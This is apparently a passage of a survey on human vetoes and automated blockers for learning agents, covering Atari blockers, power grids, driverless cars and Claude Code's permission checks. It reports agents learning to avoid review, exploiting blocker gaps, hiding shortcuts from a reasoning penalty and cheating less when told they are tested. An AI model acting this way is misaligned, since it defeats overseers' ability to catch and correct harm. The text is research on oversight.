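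*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. It describes a safely interruptible agent as one that can learn even if its operator interrupts it constantly and in the worst possible way. A mistaken veto therefore does no lasting damage to the policy, but the agent also learns nothing from a correct one. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward function, so the agent doesn't need to learn from the operator. If rain would ruin the robot and the reward doesn't reflect this, a safely interruptible robot will keep going out in the rain.

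### Where the guarantees stop

Both papers' convergence proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a perfect veto prevents. If the operator always stops the robot in front of a forklift, the estimate for "go" never changes, and the proofs no longer establish what the robot will prefer. It keeps proposing "go" if the estimate starts at 8.1, but may never propose it if the estimate starts at 0. Adding random exploration doesn't restore the guarantee, because the operator vetoes the exploratory moves as well.

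Orseau and Armstrong get round this by having the system ignore some interruptions. A press of the stop button takes effect with a probability $\theta$ that rises towards 1 as training continues. One schedule their proof allows, for the $n$th visit to a state, is

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On the 100th visit, the button fails 10% of the time. If the operator presses it on each of 10,000 visits, it fails about 200 times in total. The proof also allows schedules with fewer failures, but the total must keep growing as visits continue. Such failures may be acceptable in a simulator, but they would defeat the purpose of a veto next to a real forklift.

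In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) find another limit when they add an adversary to the agent and operator. A designer must then trade off the probability that the agent ends up following the best policy against the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation the adversary creates.

The proofs also assume tabular learning, which stores a separate number for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update in one state changes the estimates in others. A deep Q-network trained under a veto might still ignore overrides, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

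Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the training process adapts when an agent's actions start to have different effects, but a trained policy with frozen weights won't. A veto added after training therefore gives a frozen policy no new incentive to avoid review, although retraining on data from deployment can introduce one.

Kenton and colleagues also question Langlois and Everitt's method of identifying the two incentives from a diagram of causes and effects. Two reasonable readings of the same diagram can lead to opposite conclusions about what a system has an incentive to influence. The criticism carries some weight because Everitt worked on both papers. It doesn't affect the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa, which are based on the update equations.

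### Policy gradients and current agents

Many agents built in 2025 and 2026, including those based on language models, learn by policy gradients. These methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good rewards follow them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods like these can be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The agent chose once among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the overseer tended to execute actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and had an expected reward of −0.46. Direct maximisation learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0, and its expected reward was −0.54. It neither ignored the overrides, as Q-learning did,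 nor exploited them. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

More can be worked out for a system that records proposed actions, which suits these methods better. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and $G_t$ for the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, the usual formula for improving total reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_{\phi} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_{\phi}(\hat{a}_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

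Any reward the robot gains or loses because of a veto is part of $G_t$, so training favours proposals that the operator won't veto and routes with fewer vetoes that reduce its reward. The formula leaves out some of the effect if the overseer tests the policy in a separate simulation, as in the three-state experiment, because the simulated actions are not in the record. This argument shows the direction in which training pushes the policy, but experiments are needed to find out how far a large network would move in that direction.

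Most modern policy-gradient methods also use a critic, a second network that predicts reward and guides the policy, or actor. Kenton and colleagues use this design to show how an incentive can be overlooked. The actor and critic together influence the world, because the actor follows the critic's guidance. But the critic's only objective is accurate prediction, so a diagram that treats it as the sole decision-maker shows no incentive to influence the world.

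*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adapts the modified-action model to drones that can't observe everything around them and so rely on a memory of recent observations. During an override, this memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose. In simulation, drones were more likely to collide after regaining control, even when the override had been safe. The best of three new memory designs that account for interruptions cut these collisions by 74% compared with a standard recurrent policy.

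Conrad and colleagues studied how overrides affect a policy in use, not whether training teaches a drone to avoid them. Their remedy complicates that question because it gives the policy information about interruptions, which the policy could use to behave differently around them. Engineers who train such a policy with overrides should therefore check for both incentives.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. For agents trained with a human veto, the framework could help measure the effect of a rejection penalty separately from that of the task reward.

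### What a penalty for rejection rewards

A penalty gives the agent a direct signal about rejected actions, which helped on average in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. But the proof that Q-learning ignores overrides assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action. A penalty for being overruled violates this assumption. It lowers the value of states with strict reviewers, which gives even a Q-learning agent a reason to avoid them.

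Consider again the robot one step from the crossing, but now suppose the crossing is clear and "go" is the right action. Carrying on is worth 7.3 and the unreviewed aisle 7.0. The operator sometimes vetoes "go" by mistake, and the system records the veto against the proposed action. The robot turns into the unreviewed aisle once the rate of mistaken vetoes passes a threshold, which depends on the penalty:

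| Penalty for a rejection | Mistaken vetoes that make the robot avoid review |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than about 40% |
| 5 | More than about 5.5% |
| 20 | More than about 1.5% |

Ordinary operators have false rejection rates of roughly 2% to 14%, which can exceed the two lower thresholds. A penalty large enough for a robot to learn from quickly could therefore lead it to avoid review even when it behaves well. Rewarding interventions isn't a solution either, since one team found that its agent then misbehaved so that people would keep taking over.

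Several methods explicitly aim to reduce interventions. Peng and colleagues, for example, say their mobile-robot method aims for a policy that minimises human intervention and best captures human preferences. The preferences matter because interventions can fall without any improvement in behaviour, as with RLIF when it had no reward for success. An agent may also learn actions that its overseer misjudges, as happened when the overseer was an automatic blocker in the Atari game Road Runner.

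Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) gives related evidence from a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Google says that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

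This experiment shows that penalizing what a checker can see can reduce the visible signs of a problem while the problem grows. It did not test a veto, because the penalty applied to text and nobody blocked an action.

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it has been told about a check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57% of attempts without the added text and 53% with it. The researcher calls the work very tentative and chose the prompt that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. The experiment involved no veto and doesn't show which part of training produced the difference.

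Vetoes can become less frequent because the agent does less harm or because it has learned to avoid being flagged, so engineers need a separate measure of harm to tell which. Suppose vetoes drop from 50 to 10 per 1,000 actions during training. If random audits of unflagged actions keep finding about 5 harmful ones per 1,000, the agent has probably improved. If the audits find 30, much of the harm has moved to actions the flags miss. The audits should take place after the actions and carry no penalty in training, because otherwise the agent can learn to satisfy them too.

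## Training a model to take over the operator's vetoes

A game-playing agent may need 100 million steps of practice. An operator checking one step a second would need more than three years without a break, so engineers have tried to automate the checking. A learned blocker is a model trained on an operator's past vetoes to make the same decisions. Unlike a formal shield, it needs no written safety rule, but there is no proof that it will recognise a hazard missing from its examples.

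### The Atari experiment

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built learned blockers for three Atari games. Nothing in these games is truly harmful, so the team declared some outcomes catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote.

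A player can avoid all of these hazards at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. The team left out hazards such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

The experiment had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a member of the team watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked the untrained agent's catastrophic actions. The system stored each screen image and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked it. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action.
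2. The team paused the game and trained an image classifier, the blocker, to predict the labels.
3. The blocker replaced the person and supervised alone for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. The team wanted almost no missed hazards and accepted that the blocker would reject more safe actions as a result. They describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. For example, if the lowest score for any hazard in a labeled test set is 0.35, a threshold of 0.3 catches every hazard in the set, while 0.5 could miss several.

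A low threshold becomes a bigger problem as the agent improves. Suppose it also rejects 5% of harmless actions. Early in Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so there would be about eight mistaken vetoes for every correct one. Once catastrophes fell to one in 100,000 observations, there would be about 5,000. Each mistaken veto would bring a penalty that could make the agent overcautious.

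The team used two methods to replace a blocked action. In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker substituted a fixed replacement, which was "up" in Pong and the agent's own action without "fire" in Space Invaders. In Road Runner, they used action pruning, where the blocked action never reaches the game and the agent receives a penalty and chooses again. The blocker never rejects the action with the lowest score, so the agent always has a move left, though that move may still be dangerous. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the lowest score is 0.6, the blocker still allows the action that scores 0.6.

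### Two successes and a partial failure

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the team had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. These results are good evidence that a learned blocker can be reliable when the hazard is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

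In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

An earlier Road Runner blocker had failed late in training. The game has a flaw that lets an agent earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of struggling with the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by waiting in the top right corner for the Coyote. The blocker did not recognise the danger, probably because the position looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

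The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Even a few mistakes in the operator's vetoes can therefore make the trained blocker much less safe. People in the approval experiments described earlier missed between 24% and 61% of hazards, and a blocker trained on their decisions would learn to let similar hazards through.

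### Why penalties alone did not suffice

A simpler plan is to penalise catastrophes until the agent stops causing them, without a permanent blocker. Saunders and colleagues tested this by letting a person block actions at first and then switching to penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. The catastrophe rate fell but didn't appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

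In Pong, the team traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that plays well rarely visits dangerous states, so nearly all its updates come from safe ones. Those updates also change weights the network uses in dangerous states, and the effect of the penalty fades until the agent tries the penalized action again. The table shows how often trained Pong agents attempted a catastrophe per episode with a blocker in place.

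| | Picks actions at random from its policy's probabilities | Always picks the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both columns, but removing only the randomness did not. In an agent that had mastered Pong and was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The ordinary agent made 0.012 attempts per episode, so without a blocker it would cause about 12 catastrophes in 1,000 episodes. Saunders and colleagues therefore keep the blocker in place permanently.

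### How much labelling a blocker needs

The same team estimates the operator's working time, $C$, with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

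$\rho$ was low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the team treats as a lower limit for people, it would take 14 days.

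So the better the agent already behaves, the longer it takes to train a blocker for it. The team suggests, among other things, using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training or in a simulator. If such an agent reduced $\rho$ to 10, the 120 examples would take 16 minutes.

Testing a blocker also requires many examples. If it catches all 120 hazards in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to catch about 3,000 test hazards without a miss, and collecting those would take 111 hours of labelling at Pong's rates. Harder games would take longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

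### When the agent changes

A classifier's test results apply to cases like those in its test set, but a learning agent keeps changing the cases the blocker has to classify. This problem is known as distribution shift, and the penalties make it worse because they discourage only the harmful actions that the blocker catches. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions per million steps, and the blocker catches 999 of them. Training reduces the kinds of action it catches to 1 per million steps, because each one brings a penalty. The kind it misses brings no penalty, and if it also earns reward, as in Road Runner, it might increase from 1 to 100 per million steps. The blocker would then miss 100 of 101 harmful actions with the same weights and threshold as before.

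Vetoes can also leave gaps in the training data while the person is still labelling. In Space Invaders, an agent that had been blocked from shooting the left barrier learned to stay to the left of it, where it would not be penalised. It rarely moved under the other two barriers, so the person had few chances to label shots at them. The team estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

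A blocker can score well on test data and still prevent few accidents during training. In one grid world from *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), an agent must reach a goal without entering the water. Blockers trained on 1,000 human-labelled steps caught at least 96% of hazards in test data. Yet a standard policy-gradient agent entered the water 157 times during training with a blocker and 188 times without one, a reduction of 16%. Distribution shift is a likely reason, though the team did not investigate the gap.

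The team did much better with an agent that first learned to predict the effects of its actions and then planned with those predictions. This agent entered the water 22 times with a blocker and only 100 times without one, so part of the improvement came from the agent itself.

### Looking ahead, relabelling and asking again

Some hazards become unavoidable before the dangerous action comes up. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a learned model to predict the next several steps before each action. Several blockers score each predicted step, and the system intervenes if the highest average score for any step exceeds the threshold. If the average scores for the next three steps are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.7, it intervenes now, even though the immediate action looks safe. A planning controller then chooses the fallback action. This approach suits continuous actions such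 as steering better than the Atari methods do.

In simulated control tasks, this system caused fewer catastrophes than a version of the 2017 method that used the same blocker and fallback controller. The two also differed in their penalties and exploration, so looking ahead may not explain the whole difference. The system also adds a second model, which can be wrong about unfamiliar states.

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to have the operator label again. When the agent's behaviour changes, the operator returns for another session and the engineers retrain the blocker. By the labour formula, a later session takes more labour because the agent is better and $\rho$ is therefore higher. Cai and colleagues reduce this labour by reusing old demonstrations. Their intervention model compares the expert's stored actions with the current agent's, so its labels stay up to date without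 new human work. But the stored actions cover only states in which the expert has already acted.

With selective queries, the operator returns only for unfamiliar or risky cases. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says it would be better to train the blocker before the agent starts learning, or to have the agent detect novel situations and ask only then. The 2017 paper describes a variant for tasks that can wait. The system blocks any action that may lead somewhere new and sends it to a person to judge later, so the operator doesn't need to be ready at every moment. However, the novelty detector must not miss any new hazard, and the Road Runner agent found its new way of dying in a familiar level.

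Plaut and colleagues' negative result about agents that ask less and less often explains why some such contact with a person is necessary. The Atari operator stopped supervising entirely after 4.5 hours, which was safe in Pong because the hazard always looked the same.

### Calibrated abstention

A blocker can also abstain when it is unsure. It might pass actions that score below 0.1, reject those above 0.6 and send the rest to the operator. The thresholds need recalibrating as the agent changes, and the operator's decisions can provide the data for this.

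Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a method of this kind for robots that imitate a person. The robot draws an interval around its own proposed action and asks for help when the interval is wide. Each time the person shows what they would do, the system adjusts the interval's width, $q$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\left(\text{err}_t - \alpha\right)$$

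Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\eta$ is a step size and $p_t$ is the probability of getting an answer at that step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $p_t = 0.5$, an error widens the interval by 0.09 and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.01. If $p_t$ were 0.1, both changes would be five times as large, to make up for the missing answers.

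In the long run, the error rate approaches the target even if the cases keep changing, a situation KnowNo's guarantee does not cover. In tests, after a robot arm had learned to wipe a surface in a straight line, the person switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for help more often than one that relied on ensemble disagreement, and it learned the new motion faster.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, while the guarantee applies to the long run. An error rate of 10% would also be far too high for serious hazards. The method predicts what the person would do, so a blocker would need a version that predicts harm. That version would also have to randomly check actions the blocker allows, because otherwise no answer would reveal a missed hazard and the limits would never tighten.

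### Learning when to call a person

Newer systems train a gating agent, a separate model that decides when the learning agent should hand over control. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025) describes one such system. Its gating agent compares the Q-value of calling a person with that of leaving the learning agent in control. When it calls, the person drives for a few steps, rates whether the call was justified, and says whether this intervention went better than the previous one.

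The comparisons train a reward model. If $R(\sigma)$ is the model's total score for an intervention $\sigma$, the predicted chance that the person prefers it to the previous one, $\sigma'$, is

$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{e^{R(\sigma)}}{e^{R(\sigma)} + e^{R(\sigma')}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance. The gating agent's reward combines this model's scores with the person's ratings. The learning agent gets −1 for the step before each call. It never copies the person's driving, so the person's clumsy driving does less damage.

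Xue and colleagues tested the method with students in a driving simulator, with random delays in the controls. The students reported less stress and needed less concentration than with methods that require them to watch constantly. But the trained agent completed only 40% of test drives. It also had more safety violations per drive than an agent trained with RLIF (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps because it got further along the road.

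People give ratings only after the gating agent has called, so nobody tells it when it should have called but let a hazard pass. The preference model may generalise to these missed hazards, but it learns from the same interventions.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of UniIntervene++, checks whether a robot's estimated progress has stalled over several steps. If it has, the system steers the robot towards a promising state from a memory of past interventions. *Q-OIL* (2026) supports the use of trends. It found that people tended to take over after progress had levelled off or dropped, while the estimated values of single actions barely differed between moments when people intervened and moments when they didn't. A blocker that receives only the current state and action may therefore lack the information behind the operator's decision, at least when people intervene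 to help with a task.

UniIntervene learns its gate in advance, so the gate can become outdated as the robot's policy improves. UniIntervene++ avoids this by continuing to learn during training. The table compares the three systems with methods that rely on a person to decide when to intervene.

| System | Compared with | Steps involving a person | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained gate | RLIF | 39.5%, against 100% | 40%, against 19% |
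| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL | 14.6%, against 34.3% | 88%, against 81% |
| UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL | 0.77%, against 54.0% | 90%, against 84% |

The first row includes the time people spent watching as well as driving. The other two include only steps under human control, so the rows don't show which system saves the most work.

UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover as a fallback outside the learned gate. People took over mostly early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states. The gate's reward includes a penalty for using automated help but none for a human takeover, so it doesn't directly train the gate to avoid takeovers. UniIntervene's stated objective, however, subtracts a penalty for each human intervention, which can create the incentive described earlier to avoid oversight.

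UniIntervene is less reliable when a failure resembles nothing in its memory, and it can step in too early or too late if its estimate of progress is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that UniIntervene++ depends heavily on its scripted plan for each task. Without the script, and without human corrections to replace it, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

The 0.77% figure leaves out the work of writing that script. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out more generally that takeovers can become rarer while total oversight work grows, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and maintaining the automatic checks. The survey also finds that neither operators' judgement nor learned gates have been shown to detect every unsafe state. A measurement of the labour saved should therefore include the hours of preparation and standby,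 and the hazards that both the gate and the person missed.

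## Veto systems in power grids, driverless cars and software agents

Few veto systems in use today have been measured for both the labour they save and the hazards they miss. Those in power grids, driverless cars and software agents are still worth examining step by step, because their designers have had to decide how every part of the veto process works. Grid agents trained by reinforcement learning work mostly in simulation, while driverless cars and coding agents already send requests to people every day.

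### Power grids: an alarm before the blackout

Grid operators must keep the current in every line below a safe limit. They can reroute it cheaply by changing the connections inside a substation, or pay power stations to change their output. Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of competitions in which software agents do this job in a simulator. If a line stays overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnects and its current shifts to other lines, which may then fail too. The run ends when the grid can no longer meet demand.

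*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition of the competition in which an agent with little confidence in its own actions could call for help by raising an alarm and naming one of three regions where it expected trouble. The rules modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

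An alarm has to leave a person time to study the problem. The ideal is 35 minutes before a blackout, and alarms outside a window of 10 to 60 minutes don't count. An alarm sent $m$ minutes before a blackout scores

$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{m-35}{25}\right)^2\right] \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 20 minutes ahead scores 64 for the right region and 43 for the wrong one. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the published scores match only the squared version.) Avoiding a blackout altogether scores 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

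No operator took part to respond to alarms, and an alarm had no effect on the grid, so the agent kept acting after raising one. The organisers compared the alarm times with the time of any blackout. This tests whether an agent can predict its own failure, but not whether a person with half an hour's warning could have prevented a blackout.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all its runs, so most of its alarms were not followed by a blackout. Some of these may have marked real dangers that the agent then avoided, but they would have looked like false alarms to an operator.

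The winning agent used a neural network to predict the effects of up to four actions in a row and checked the best sequences in a simulator. It raised an alarm only if none of these sequences relieved the overload. The runner-up relied mainly on hand-written rules. Both agents drew on actions that an earlier competition winner had learned, but neither simply followed a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no papers by the winning teams, so details are scarce.

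Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule, which fires when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 runs for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for a capable one. Adding a simulation of the next line failure raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent clears many overloads by itself, so the rule wastes its alarm budget on them. The failures that remain are harder to foresee, so a more capable agent may need a better alarm.

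The scoring also gives an agent that has just raised an alarm an incentive to let the grid fail at the predicted time, because it could gain alarm points that way and would lose 200 points for a later blackout without warning. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of agents doing this in the failed runs.

### Adding the grid operator

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that adds a human operator to an agent originally trained to run a grid alone. A monitor checks for overloads and line failures, and the agent recommends actions in under three seconds, with a forecast of their effects. The system follows the approval rule, executing an action only after the operator confirms it. Failing to respond is dangerous here because it leaves the overload in place.

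AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, is developing assistants of this kind for power grids, railways and air traffic control. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes the grid version, in which reinforcement-learning agents suggest actions, a separate model predicts when an agent is likely to fail, and a control-room screen shows warnings, along with suggestions that the operator can adopt. As of February 2026, the team planned to combine these components in April on a virtual machine at RTE, the French grid operator. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the software, classes it as a "sandbox" project on its *AINETUS* page.

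The project runs until March 2027. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on the EU research database CORDIS, covers work up to September 2025. By then, the team had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust.

The project also funded a study of working operators. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT already uses in its control room. GridOptions searches for a varied set of good plans to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning. The operator opens the tool, compares the plans and the load each would put on the lines, and chooses one or none. Staff carry out the switching themselves, so the tool has no effect on the grid if the operator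 ignores it.

All eight senior operators who use the tool completed a guided exercise of 11 steps, half of them without any help. Three then used it freely and rated their workload at almost zero and its usability at 92 out of 100. The team had picked two of the three because they did well in the exercise, which may have inflated the ratings. More importantly, the test included no poor recommendations, so it can't show whether operators would reject one.

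### Driverless cars: the vehicle can refuse the answer

In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run driverless vehicles. In remote assistance, a person in an office helps a vehicle whose software can't interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure. The software triggers the request for help.

A Motional car usually stops safely and sends a remote human agent a view of the scene with a proposed plan. The human agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is safe. If the human agent can't resolve the problem, the car stays put and the company may send someone out.

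A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If nobody responds, a Motional car therefore keeps waiting for approval, while a Waymo car may work out the answer and drive on. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) reports that Aurora's driverless trucks respond to silence by making a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

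In all these designs, the vehicle's software keeps control and can reject a suggestion it classifies as unsafe. The machine can therefore overrule the person, the reverse of the veto at the warehouse crossing. This protects against a human agent who misses a cyclist in the suggested path, but probably less well against one who misreads a police officer's signal, because the car requests help when its software can't interpret the scene.

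The table shows what the companies disclosed about staffing, delay and direct control.

| Company | Remote staff | Network delay | Can a person move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania, number not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" in Michigan | 100–140 ms | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas, number not given | Not given | No |
| Nuro | US, number not given | A few hundred ms | No |
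| Tesla | Texas and California, number not given | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, in the US and the Philippines | Median one way: 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Only to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | US, number not given | Not given | No |

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the companies disclosed how often people step in. Waymo states only that requests for help per mile have fallen, and treats the numbers as a trade secret. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't show the total number of interactions.

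Waymo's staffing limits how much human help each ride can get. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty, 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Even if all 70 worked without a pause, they could spend an average of only 106 seconds on each ride. The true average must be lower, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

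The delays explain why remote staff don't try to prevent collisions. With Waymo's median delay, a car at 30 mph covers about 7 metres while a signal travels to the Philippines and back. If the remote worker also takes five seconds to decide, the car covers another 67 metres. A person can therefore advise on a route, but the car must do its own emergency braking.

The companies keep records of remote sessions for safety reviews. Motional also uses human-reviewed plans as training data, so a mistaken approval could affect later driving. The company reports no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and May Mobility withheld their incident details as confidential. In 2025, an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that Waymo's programme followed an industry standard for remote assistance, but following the standard doesn't show how often remote agents give wrong answers.

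These systems already operate on public roads. The companies' replies leave open whether reinforcement learning trained the driving software.

### Software agents: from approval prompts to an automatic check

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with access to a computer can delete a file or transfer money by mistake because of a misunderstanding. Developers therefore often make the agent ask before consequential steps. The best-documented example is Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning.

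Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The user saw the command and could approve it, reject it or tell the program not to ask again. If the user didn't answer, the command didn't run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier company report. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so comparing the two rates doesn't reliably show how carefully users reviewed commands either.

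Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These testers missed hazards far more often than people in the experiments described earlier, perhaps because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose.

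Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version of the check, which has three tiers:

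1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once, as do actions the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. A language model reviews everything else against more than 20 rules. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

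This reviewer follows written rules, unlike the learned blockers in the Atari games, which copied past vetoes. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also raised the share of hazards missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate after the second pass could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

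When the system blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user, or ends the program if no user is present. This limits repeated attempts, and the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block.

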